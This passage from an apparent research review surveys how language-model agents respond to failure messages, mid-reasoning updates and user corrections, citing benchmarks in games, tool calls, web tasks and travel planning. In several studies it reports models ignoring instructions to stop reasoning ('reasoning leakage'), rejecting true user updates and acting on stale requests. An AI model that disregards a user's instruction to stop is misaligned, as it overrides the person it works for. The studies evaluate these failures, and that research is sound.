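Substituting this into the definition of G gives G ≈ 0.82 log P₀ − a. When a move starts out very unlikely, log P₀ is a large negative number, so G is negative and recording the failure makes the agent more likely to repeat the move. When the move starts out likely, G is positive and recording the failure makes a repeat less likely. Recording failed moves therefore brings their probabilities closer together.

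The table shows how often greedy decoding would produce the failed move. The last column is for records that describe the failure without stating the move.

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Before the attempt | After the usual record | After a description that omits the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% | 60% |

So failure records don't always backfire. When a small model is about to make a move, the usual record makes it much less likely to repeat that move, although it would still do so more than a third of the time. The neutral reply had nearly the same leveling effect as the failure message, which suggests that even when the record helps, seeing the move in the transcript matters more than reading that it failed.

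Gumaan did not plan this analysis in advance, and part of the pattern would appear anyway, because almost any change to the transcript would somewhat weaken the link between the earlier and later probabilities. The comparison between records is stronger evidence. The models kept much more of their original preference when the description left out the move, with a slope of 0.75, compared with 0.18 when the description included it.

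How probable a move was before the attempt may also explain the gap between illegal and losing moves. Greedy decoding would have chosen 26% of the losing moves at that point, but only about 8% of the illegal ones. When Gumaan adjusted for this earlier probability, the difference between the two types was no longer clear.

### Changing the wording of the record

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), an earlier study by the same author, tested six small models on tool calls in a simulated office with calendars, contacts and files. Recording a failed call made it about 2.8 times as likely per token. As in the main games experiment, the failed actions were altered versions of correct ones, so the figure may be a poor guide to mistakes the models would make themselves.

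Changing the wording of the error message had no measurable effect on the probability that the agent would repeat the call. Gumaan tested one version cut down to the name of the error and another with an added hint that named the correct argument. Asking the agent in the system prompt not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect either.

Quoting the failed action in the message made the agent more likely to repeat it in both studies. In the games, a repeat was about 2.2 times as likely after a message with the quotation as after one without it. Many harnesses quote the failed action by default, since a Python error report includes the line of code that failed. When the same failed move was recorded twice, another repeat was about five times as likely as when it was recorded once.

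The most effective change to the text was to leave out the move and describe only what had gone wrong. For the mistakes in the main games experiment, the usual record made the whole move about 5 times as likely, and the description made it about 1.5 times as likely. Stating only that an attempt had failed worked almost as well, so most of the benefit came from removing the move. However, the description made failed moves more likely in two of the eight models, and it is less effective than the usual record against moves that a model strongly prefers (see the table above).

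### Remedies during play

Gumaan also had two of the models play whole games with different harnesses. One harness used a clean retry, which deletes the failed attempt and prompts the model again from the original transcript. Others banned any string that had already failed. The ban works outside the transcript, by blocking the last token whenever the model is about to complete a banned string.

Each figure below is an average over the two models and three games, with eight episodes per combination.

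| Harness | Failed moves that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Share of all moves that were illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual record | 72% | 81% |
| Usual record and a "do not repeat" instruction | 71% | 77% |
| Description that omits the move | 75% | 84% |
| Clean retry | 94% | 87% |
| Usual record and a ban | 3% | 79% |
| Description and a ban | 0% | 76% |

The clean retry led to the most repetition because the models used greedy decoding, which makes a model respond to the same text with the same move every time. If the model chose its words partly at random, as many deployed agents do, a clean retry could produce a different move. The usual record led to less repetition than the clean retry, which fits the earlier finding that this record lowers the probability of a model's own mistakes.

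The ban almost eliminated exact repeats, but the models played nearly as many illegal moves as before because they replaced one illegal move with another. In Othello, Qwen2.5-0.5B did this even without a ban. With the usual record, only 1% of its failed moves repeated an earlier one, but every move it made was illegal. An agent can therefore have learned nothing useful from its failures even when it rarely repeats a failed move.

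The same model did better in Connect Four, where it had enough knowledge to find legal moves. With the description and the ban together, 5% of its moves were illegal, compared with 32% under the usual record. It also won seven of eight games instead of five, but eight games are too few to show that the combination improves play.

In the tool-calling study, Gumaan found that a ban reduced exact repeats from 31% to 8% of failed actions without increasing the number of tasks solved. In one case, the agent needed to save the result of a unit conversion to a file. After the ban blocked its faulty call, it kept sending the same call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

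The "do not repeat" instruction did not clearly reduce repetition, but the agent solved 58% of 24 tasks with it and 42% without it. Gumaan doesn't have an explanation for this. The instruction may have made the agent more careful in general.

### When the effect arises in training

Gumaan tested five versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open language model, released from successive stages of its training. All five were tested on the same 60 game positions. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, already became more likely to repeat failed moves (G was −0.52 nats per token), so the effect doesn't depend on training a model to follow instructions. Copying accounted for nearly all of the effect in the base model.

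Training on example answers changed G only slightly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, changed it the most, raising it by 0.30, to −0.12. That is too close to zero to show a remaining effect. Later training on tasks with checkable answers made little difference.

The improvement after DPO came from the copying term, which fell from +0.49 in the base model to −0.23. The meaning term rose from +0.03 to +0.35, so a failure message after DPO made the move more likely than a neutral reply did, which offset much of the improvement. These results come from one small model and one training recipe, so they can't show whether DPO itself or the particular examples caused the change.

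### Illegal moves by larger models

Gumaan's largest models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind most commercial agents. Within each model family, the effect on tool calls was weaker in the larger models. The same was true in the games for SmolLM2 and Qwen3, but not for Qwen2.5. A line fitted to the tool-call results reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan argues against using the line as a prediction.

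Much larger models also make illegal moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, and had up to three attempts to give a valid response. On average, errors in following the instructions ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games at its medium reasoning setting, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games through such errors.

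Most of these errors were invalid commands rather than illegal moves. Across a wider set of 76 models, there were about 123 invalid commands and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. Some models chose an illegal move even after receiving the list of legal ones. The error message in this test quotes the illegal move. Quoting the move encouraged repetition in Gumaan's small models, but Kolasani and colleagues did not compare this message with one that leaves the move out, or report how often models repeated the same illegal move.

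*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) provides better evidence about what happens after a refusal. It tests 12 models on XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model can force a win. In one setting, the model received the current board and its legal moves after every step. In the other, it saw the board only once and had to track the position from the moves.

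When models had to track the board themselves, refused moves made up 33.3% of their commands in games they failed to win and 6.7% in games they won. A model that has lost track of the board will both make illegal moves and play badly, so this difference doesn't show that refusals caused the failures.

The researchers counted a model as having recovered if it made a legal move within its next three commands of the same turn. Without board updates, the four strongest models recovered after between 88% and 96% of refusals, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.8% and GPT-5.5 at 93.3%. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered less than 5% of the time, and each forfeited more than 300 of its 357 games before making a legal move. Large models can therefore respond well to a refusal, but not all of them do.

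Across all models, the recovery rate was 87.9% with board updates and 38.9% without them. Leaving out the two weakest models would raise the rate without updates to about 58%. In the setting with updates, the refusals also listed the legal moves, which should make recovery much easier.

But the comparison is seriously flawed because, in the setting without updates, the instructions described the normal starting position while the first message showed an endgame. Of the moves the harness refused on the first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only from the normal starting position. When Chai and colleagues corrected the instructions but still withheld the updates, GPT-5.5's win rate rose from 9.5% to 38.1% on a set of positions it had solved before. The incorrect instructions may therefore have contributed to many of the refused moves.

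The recovery rate also doesn't distinguish between repeating an illegal move and trying a new one. A model that tracks the board incorrectly can try a different illegal move each time without copying an earlier one. Testing large models for Gumaan's effect would require measuring a failed move's probability before and after the refusal, or at least counting exact repeats.

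## Experiments that interrupt a model while it reasons

Feedback can arrive while a model is still reasoning, unlike an error message, which reaches an agent after its action has failed. In the travel-desk example, the seat reading came in halfway through the reasoning about flight B. A model interrupted this way has to change course with its unfinished reasoning still in the transcript. Wu and colleagues tested how well models do this in a study that first appeared in October 2025 and was published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

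### Cutting into a reasoning trace

The researchers used the two-stage procedure described earlier, in which a message interrupts a partial trace and the model continues from there. To place the interruptions, they first let the model solve each problem undisturbed, which gave a full trace of T tokens. They then cut it after the first X·T tokens, with X set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The main measure is accuracy at each cut point:

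A(X) = Pr(a′ = a* | X, u)

Here a′ is the model's answer after the update u, and a* is the right answer once u applies.

Wu and colleagues adapted published problems so that the update would matter. OpenAI's GPT-5 altered some details of each problem, the model being tested received the altered version, and the update restored the original. One original problem asks for the greatest possible perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 8 and a third side of whole-number length, which is 8 + 8 + 15 = 31. The altered version asks for the least perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length, which is 10 + 10 + 2 = 22. A model that ignores the update will answer 22. In programming problems, the alteration might change the name of a function or the size of an input, and some updates also supplied test cases. The researchers checked every example by hand and rewrote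 the faulty ones, which made up less than 20%. The final collection has 1,401 problems.

Models may have seen the published problems in training and could simply recall the answers. To check, the researchers gave them the altered problems with no update, and the models almost never produced the original answers. A model might still recognize a problem once the update has restored it, but that would raise its score and make interruptions look less harmful than they are.

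The problems came from four sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and LiveCodeBench (programming). The main results cover three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The models received advance notice in a system prompt that the user might send updates between special tags, with an instruction to take these into account.

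### The jury's scores

In one of the programming problems, a jury scores each band at an event. In the altered version, scores run from 0 to y, and the update corrects this to 1 to y. With b bands, the correction reduces the number of ways to award the scores from (y + 1)ᵇ to yᵇ, so any count based on the old range is wrong.

When Wu and colleagues inserted only the tagged update, the model repeated the correction, compared it with the original problem statement, and alternated between the two ranges. They call this self-doubt, meaning that the model questions whether an update is correct and continues with its original reasoning.

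A second version surrounded the update with a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying that it had received an update, had verified that the user sent it, and needed to revise its reasoning. The model then accepted the new range, noted that each band had y possible scores, and recognized that this changed its earlier analysis.

The first version was somewhat confusing because the transcript contained both ranges, and the newer one appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, where users don't normally write. Only the tags and the system prompt indicated who had sent it.

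### Late updates and harder problems

Without the added sentences, updates reduced accuracy by up to 60%, and updates late in the trace reduced it most. The researchers found the same pattern when they grouped interruptions by characters already written instead of by the fraction of the trace. Letting Qwen3-8B finish its paragraph before interrupting it made no real difference.

When updates arrived 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the resulting errors. Self-doubt varied widely between models, with GPT-OSS showing very little, and was more common in mathematics than in programming. The 80% estimate also depends on GPT-5's classification of the errors, which agreed with the researchers' own labels in 88% of the 50 cases they labeled.

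On GSM8K and MATH-500, the added sentences removed the loss completely, and a reworded version of them worked about as well. The sentences contain no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to solve the corrected problem. They had failed because they did not act on the correction.

On AIME and LiveCodeBench, the sentences recovered only part of the loss, and Qwen3 remained especially weak at programming. Accepting the update is probably not enough on these problems, because the model also has to find and redo every step in a long trace that depended on the old condition.

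Another option is to stop the model and restart it with the corrected problem. If the second attempt is as long as a full run, the total is one full run plus the reasoning done before the update, or 1.9 times a full run for an update that arrives 90% of the way through. When GPT-OSS continued with the added sentences instead, it never used more than 1.1 times its original reasoning on programming problems, whenever the update arrived, and it kept about 95% of its uninterrupted accuracy. Continuing also took less reasoning than restarting in most other cases. But on hard mathematics problems, where accuracy remained well below normal, a restart may be worth the extra reasoning.

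### When doubt is useful

The added sentences are written as if the model had verified the update, but it has not. A harness that attached them to every message would also label false updates as verified. Wu and colleagues tested only true updates, but a related experiment tested how models respond to false or irrelevant text in their reasoning.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started with correct traces from nine open-weight models. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90%, and changed the last step before the cut. Some changes were misleading, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were irrelevant, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times from each altered trace, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least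 five of the eight answers were right.

Most models recovered almost every time, and larger ones did so more reliably. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" were central to recovery. Accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the trace, keeping its content but removing many of these phrases. Recovering from irrelevant and misleading insertions sometimes made traces more than 200% longer.

The doubt that leads a model to reject a true update can therefore also protect it from a false one. The same trade-off exists between yielding and stubborn agents, but here it occurs within a single chain of reasoning.

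In this experiment, early insertions did more damage than late ones, whereas in the tests by Wu and colleagues late updates were the hardest to use. Both results make sense if models rely heavily on what they have already written. A long, correct trace would help a model dismiss a false step, but a long trace based on an outdated condition would make it harder for the model to accept a true update. The comparison is loose, though, because in this experiment the inserted text was not presented as a message from a user and all the models had already solved every problem.

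### Inside the trace or in a new user turn

Chat products usually deliver a user's message as a new turn. To imitate this, Wu and colleagues ended the model's reasoning partway through, added the update as a user message, and let the model respond.

Putting the update in a user turn worked better than inserting it alone into the trace, but slightly worse than inserting it with the added sentences. The gap was widest for Magistral on GSM8K and MATH-500. The test does not isolate the effect of placement, because the user turn did not include the added sentences. The user turn and the added sentences may both help because they make clear that the user sent the update.

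Some models also had trouble with the format. Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning per response and often failed to open and close a second one properly. The researchers therefore accepted any correct final answer regardless of format, but Qwen3 and Magistral still scored fairly low.

A third option is to put the new information in several places at once. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) lets an existing model think, write its answer and receive input at the same time, without extra training. The method keeps the reasoning and the answer as separate streams of text and adjusts the numbers that encode word order, so that the model processes each stream as part of an ordinary conversation.

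They tested this on MATH-500 problems that GPT-5 had split in two, with the second part adding a missing fact or correcting an error. The system inserted the second part into the prompt, the reasoning and the answer together. When the second part arrived early, models were almost as accurate as when they had the whole problem from the start. Accuracy fell as the delay grew, and it fell further on another set of problems split into five or six parts on average. Some of this decline may have occurred because the system could not use information that arrived after the model had finished.

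### Larger and smaller models

When Wu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, the larger models handled updates better on the two easier problem sets. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost up to 75% of its original accuracy on these sets. The versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters kept their accuracy there but not on the harder AIME. The 32-billion version also had the largest increase in reasoning after an AIME update.

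Even with the added sentences, one small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, stayed below its uninterrupted accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B depended less on the sentences than the 20-billion-parameter version, though it still showed some self-doubt.

### Requests to stop or hurry

Users may also interrupt a model just to get an answer sooner. Wu and colleagues tested this both by ending the reasoning outright and by asking the model to hurry.

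When the researchers ended the reasoning early on hard problems, models often continued it inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, some of it appeared as long code comments. The model had ignored the instruction to stop and kept the user waiting, but judged by accuracy alone, it would seem to have coped well. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found leakage in newer small models, in nearly half of early stops for Qwen3.5-4B and about a fifth for Gemma 4 E4B.

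Requests to hurry sometimes caused panic, in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately and gives a worse answer. Wu and colleagues counted a case as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining context limit before it stopped reasoning. On hard problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, but in 4.6% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B version (52.8% against 30.7%).

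In one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of 210 possible draws win a prize. Exactly one draw wins the grand prize, so the chance that a prize-winning draw won the grand prize is 1/115. After the request to hurry, the model repeated these counts but gave the chance as 1/105.

### Several updates, actions and commercial models

Each update test contained only one update, which was correct and necessary. This design favors models that accept every correction, as do most of the revision experiments. Real users may send several corrections or contradict themselves, and an agent playing a game that keeps changing may receive many state updates while it reasons.

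The models in these tests also had no environment to act in, so a late update could make their reasoning out of date but never left them with actions to undo, such as a half-finished booking. Timing may affect agents differently. In simulated web tasks, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that large models did best with late interruptions, while smaller ones did worse.

The procedure doesn't work with most commercial models, so Wu and colleagues instead turned off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and had it write its reasoning as part of its answer. Self-doubt, panic and leakage all appeared, but the model performed far below its normal level in this setup, so the result is weak evidence about how it usually behaves.

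Commercial systems have since become easier to interrupt. OpenAI offers mid-turn steering for its GPT-6 models, but not for earlier ones. This feature starts a new response that includes the user's message, so it resembles the user-turn version of the experiment more than an insertion into the trace. Researchers could use it to run a similar test on a leading commercial model.

The problem is more obvious in voice assistants, because people often talk over them. *EchoChain* (2026) interrupted voice models mid-answer with information that should have changed the answer. Across 200 conversations, no model passed more than half of the tests. A paired version without the overlap suggests that the interruption itself, rather than the difficulty of the task, caused many of the failures. Most experiments on written reasoning lack such a control. They compare an interrupted run with an uninterrupted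 run on the original problem, so they can't fully separate the effect of the interruption from that of starting with the wrong problem.

### Training models to take updates

Models normally learn to reason about questions that stay the same, so one remedy is to interrupt them during training. *SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models that alternate between reasoning and searching for information.

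The researchers were trying to fix a failure they call answer-target anchoring, in which a model finds the information for a new question but still answers the old one. For example, a user might ask which team Louis Dunbar played for and then, while the model is still working, ask how many countries that team has visited. The model needs to keep what it has found (the Harlem Globetrotters) and use it to answer the second question. An anchored model looks up the number of countries but replies with the team's name.

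The researchers turned multi-step questions into sequences of user messages and trained models on them with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They randomly varied the timing of the messages. If the model answered an earlier question too soon, they removed that answer from the transcript so it would not influence later reasoning.

Some models also received a second reward for changing direction. For each passage of reasoning h that follows an interruption, a separate model measures how similar it is to the user's messages with the new one included (p) and without it (n):

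Δ(h) = sim(h, p) − sim(h, n)

A positive Δ means that the reasoning has moved toward the new request. The extra reward increases with the average Δ.

The comparison model, Search-R1, had the same search tool and training budget, but its training included no interruptions. The first column of scores in the table is an average calculated from the paper's results on the same four sets of questions, asked all at once.

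| Model and training | Whole question at the start | Question arrives in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no interruptions | 33.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with interruptions | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with interruptions and second reward | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, no interruptions | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with interruptions | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with interruptions and second reward | 42.8% | 45.1% |

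The smaller model, when trained without interruptions, lost about two thirds of its accuracy if the question arrived in stages. Training with interruptions closed most of this gap and did not make the model worse at ordinary questions. Qwen3-4B had much less room to improve, and the second reward added only half a point. Some trained models did better with staged questions than with whole ones, perhaps because the user's messages had already divided the problem into steps.

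These results may not apply to self-doubt. A follow-up question changes only what the model should answer, whereas the jury correction made part of the earlier reasoning false. The training also rewarded models for following each new message, so they got no practice rejecting mistaken ones.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to read, think and write in parallel, so that new text can reach the model without stopping its reasoning. On MATH-500, this cut the delay for Qwen3-4B by about 42% compared with ordinary training on the same material, and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 64.0%. The model received each question piece by piece while it was already working on the solution. None of the later pieces corrected an earlier one, so the experiment did not measure whether such a model would revise reasoning that an update had made wrong.

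## Simulated users who change or correct a request

A web agent may already have opened pages and filled in forms when the user corrects it, and it may have to redo some of that work. *When Users Change Their Mind* uses a benchmark called InterruptBench to test how well web agents handle such corrections.

### Replaying a task up to the interruption

InterruptBench uses the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, in which agents work on copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. A program checks whether each task succeeded. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each request so that it started out incomplete or wrong and a later message put it right. They then reviewed the results by hand. There are three kinds of message:

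- An addition supplies a missing requirement.
- A revision corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date or product.
- A retraction drops a condition that the user set earlier.

The first request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the original answer is still the right one. To interrupt short and long tasks at comparable points, the researchers used a replay:

1. The agent works on the first request until it finishes, and the harness counts its actions.
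2. The harness repeats those actions up to a set fraction of the run, which is 60% by default. In a run of 15 actions, it would stop after the ninth.
3. It inserts the user's message, and the agent continues from there with the website as it left it.

The main measure is the success curve, which shows how many tasks the agent has completed within k actions of the message:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 𝟙[τᵢ ≤ k]

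N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needed after the user's message to complete task i. 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If SR(10) is 0.5, the agent completed half of the tasks within ten actions of the message.

For all six models, the share of tasks completed rose quickly over about the first ten actions after the interruption and then levelled off. After an addition to the request, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%. Runs without an interruption averaged only 11 to 15 actions in this setting, so ten actions is nearly enough to redo the task from the start.

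The table compares agents that received the message with agents that never did. In both cases, the checker judged the result against the corrected request. The percentages come from the paper's counts of successes and failures. (Its appendices swap two column labels for revisions and retractions, so the table follows the labels in the main text, which match the success curves.)

| Model | Addition: without → with the message | Revision: without → with | Retraction: without → with |
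|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions made the most difference because an agent working from a wrong date or product can almost never reach the right answer. Retractions made the least difference. The researchers intended every message to be essential, but Opus completed 30% of the retraction tasks without the retraction message, so many of the extra conditions must have been harmless.

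Additions made agents write more but hardly changed how many actions they took. The average change ranged from one action fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. Output grew by 8% for Opus and 44% for Haiku. Haiku's increase came mostly from tasks it failed both with and without the message. In the 52 tasks that Haiku solved only with the message, it took 2.3 fewer actions and wrote 331 more tokens. (The paper's prose gives higher figures for these tasks, but they come from a different column of its table.) After retractions, every model took fewer actions, and Opus dropped from 20 to 12.

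The paper's data only weakly support its conclusion that large models do best with late interruptions and smaller ones with early ones. In the relevant table, Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results at three of the four interruption points, and Qwen3 and Mistral have identical results in another row, so some figures are probably copying errors. The pattern also doesn't hold for all of the larger models. Opus's figures rise from 47% for interruptions at 20% of the run to 57% at 80%, but Sonnet's fall from 47% to 42%.

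### Several updates in one task

In another experiment, users sent up to three updates of mixed kinds. Opus completed 5.45% of the tasks with no updates, 21.21% with one, 36.36% with two and 41.82% with three. Mistral Large 3's completion rate rose only from 3.03% to 13.94%, and more than three quarters of that gain came from the first update.

Some of this rise is due to the design, because an agent that has received one of three necessary updates still lacks the other two. The results after the third update are more informative, because by then the agents had been given all the necessary information. Even the best agent failed 58% of the tasks at that point.

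DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.21% with two updates to 20.61% with three. The researchers suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. That may be true, but the drop is only one task out of 165.

### A correction that never reached the form

In one of the map tasks, the agent accepts a correction but still gets the answer wrong. The user wants to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go." The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in the city.

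In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point, but it leaves downtown in the "From" field, so the map still shows the old route and the agent reports travel times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent changes the field to Randyland, has the site recalculate the routes, and then reads the times.

The agent accepts the correction, unlike the interrupted reasoning models whose self-doubt made them reject true updates. But the correction is only in its transcript, while the travel times come from the website. To avoid acting on a stale state, the agent has to find everything that still reflects the old request.

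An agent can acknowledge a changed goal and still fail the task, which a test that only looks for an acknowledgment would miss. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers change goals during banking, retail and airline conversations. An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and does not transfer the customer to a human. On newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But GPT-4o scored only 59.5% on the tasks themselves, even with partial credit.

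### Telling the agent midway or at the start

The agents in InterruptBench that received no message lacked information they needed, so the comparison shows that agents can use a message that arrives midway. It doesn't show whether this works as well as giving them the full request at the start, which neither the main experiments nor the appendices tested.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 tasks with one piece of information missing from the instructions. The tasks involved online tools, office work at a simulated company and software repair. Some agents received the full instructions at the start, and some never learned the missing piece. Others received it in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

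The researchers timed these messages based on how many actions an agent normally took when given full instructions. The clearest results come from the online-tool tasks, which they ran with four models. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the missing piece | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
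| After 10% of the usual actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Telling the agent midway was clearly worse than telling it at the start, unless the message came very early. One way to express this is the share of the possible benefit that a message at time t still delivers, where s is the success rate:

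share(t) = (s(t) − s(never)) / (s(start) − s(never))

For a missing goal, this share is 95% when the message arrives after 10% of the usual actions and 25% when it arrives after 30%. For a missing data source, it is 54% after 10% of the actions and about 13% after 30%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway, but by this measure most of the benefit is gone by the 30% point.

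They explain the decline by commitment, C(t), the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If V(t) is the value of the message at time t, then:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

An agent that has misunderstood the goal builds almost everything on that mistake, so C rises quickly. An agent that doesn't know which data to use can still do some useful work and may find the right source by itself. The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a late message can even do harm. Agents that learned the data source after 90% of the usual actions did worse than agents that never learned it.

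These results come from only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of missing information. The abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is also too strong. In the software-repair tasks, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the usual actions succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it and 81% for those that knew it from the start.

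In InterruptBench, a message sent 60% of the way through a run helped much more than expected from the table above. Many web tasks involve looking something up, so the agent can just repeat a search or recalculate a route. A late correction probably helps less when the agent has to rebuild a long piece of work.

An agent could also avoid the delay by asking the user early. In 300 separate sessions at the simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, with the first coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Based on the online-tool results, most of these questions probably came too late to fix a misunderstood goal.

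When an agent has only a plan to revise, it can do better if some information arrives later. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) gave two older models the same travel requirements either all at once or over two or three turns. When all the requirements came at once, GPT-4o kept to the budget in 52% of plans and Llama 3.1 70B in 44%. When the budget came last, in a second turn, these rates rose to 63% and 67%. When a different requirement, such as a room type, came last, the models kept to the budget in 47% and 45% of plans.

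The budget depends on every part of the trip, so a model can easily exceed it when changing a hotel. The models also gave too much weight to the newest message. In a separate test, a user with a fixed budget later asked for something "if possible," such as eating at highly rated restaurants, that the budget could not cover. GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of these cases and Llama in 62%.

### Revising a rejected recommendation

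In the studies so far, the user's message followed a script regardless of what the agent had proposed, whereas a shopper usually reacts to a particular product. In *SimRec*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a shopping agent that searches a catalog, reads product details and recommends one item. If the item isn't among the correct products for that request, a simulated user explains what it lacks and the agent tries again. The model that plays the user knows what the shopper needs but not which product is correct, so it can't reveal the answer.

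The agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Without special training, its first recommendation was right 19.64% of the time and its last 21.20%, and it corrected only 1.93% of its wrong first recommendations. Zhang and colleagues then trained it through trial and error in conversations with the simulated user. After that, its first recommendation was right 20.64% of the time and its last 24.08%, and it corrected 4.34% of its wrong first recommendations.

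These recovery rates are very low even after training, but the test is strict. The agent gets credit only for products on the list of correct answers, even if another item would have satisfied the shopper. The right product was also missing from the top 100 search results in more than a fifth of cases, and the agent saw only the top 20 of each search. Larger models chose the right product much more often, with Kimi K2.6 reaching 40.4%, but the paper doesn't report how many of those successes followed a rejection.

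On a second set of shopping requests, the trained agent's success rate was 9.76% with feedback and 8.06% without it. Removing access to product details had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 6.04%. Without those details, the agent can't check whether the next product is better, which limits the use of feedback about what was wrong with the last one.

A revised travel plan has to satisfy the latest request without breaking the earlier ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, measured both in 153 scripted conversations with a total of 570 user turns. Agents planned trips in detail among 40 Chinese cities, and the users added companions, changed budgets or made requests that conflicted. The benchmark keeps a list of the requirements in force at each turn t:

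Hₜ = (Hₜ₋₁ ∪ added) \ removed

Everything on the previous list still applies unless the user cancels or changes it. At the travel desk, for example, a customer who asks for a Thursday flight and then asks for a nonstop one still wants to travel on Thursday.

The table shows results for five of the 18 models. The first column of scores measures how well they carried out new requests, and the second how well they kept to earlier ones.

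| Model | New requests | Earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75% | 75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49% | 42% |

Some of these failures happened because the agent asked a question when it should have planned, or planned when it should have asked. GPT-5.4 chose the right kind of response in 75% of turns, compared with 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

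Gemini handled the first changes well, but in conversations where the user's needs kept changing, its score for earlier requests fell to 71% by the fourth turn. In the longest and most complicated conversations, an ambiguous third message reduced its score for new requests to 41%. Even with a leading model, users therefore need to check that a revised plan still includes their earlier requests.

### Does a correction last beyond the task?

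An agent may not use a user's corrections even if the harness saves them for later sessions. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025), agents served the same simulated customer ten times, with a different type of product each time. The agent could ask questions before recommending an item, and the customer then commented on the choice. The agent could still see all the earlier conversations.

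GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than simple baselines, such as recommending the most popular item, but none of them improved from one conversation to the next. GPT-5.4 did improve within a conversation as it asked more questions.

To check whether the earlier conversations contained anything useful, the researchers ran each conversation five times, kept one run with good questions about the customer's general tastes, and used it as the starting point for the next conversation. Recommendations then improved over the ten conversations, and the agent needed fewer questions. Picking one run out of five could itself raise the scores, but the result suggests that usable information was available and the agents failed to collect or apply it.

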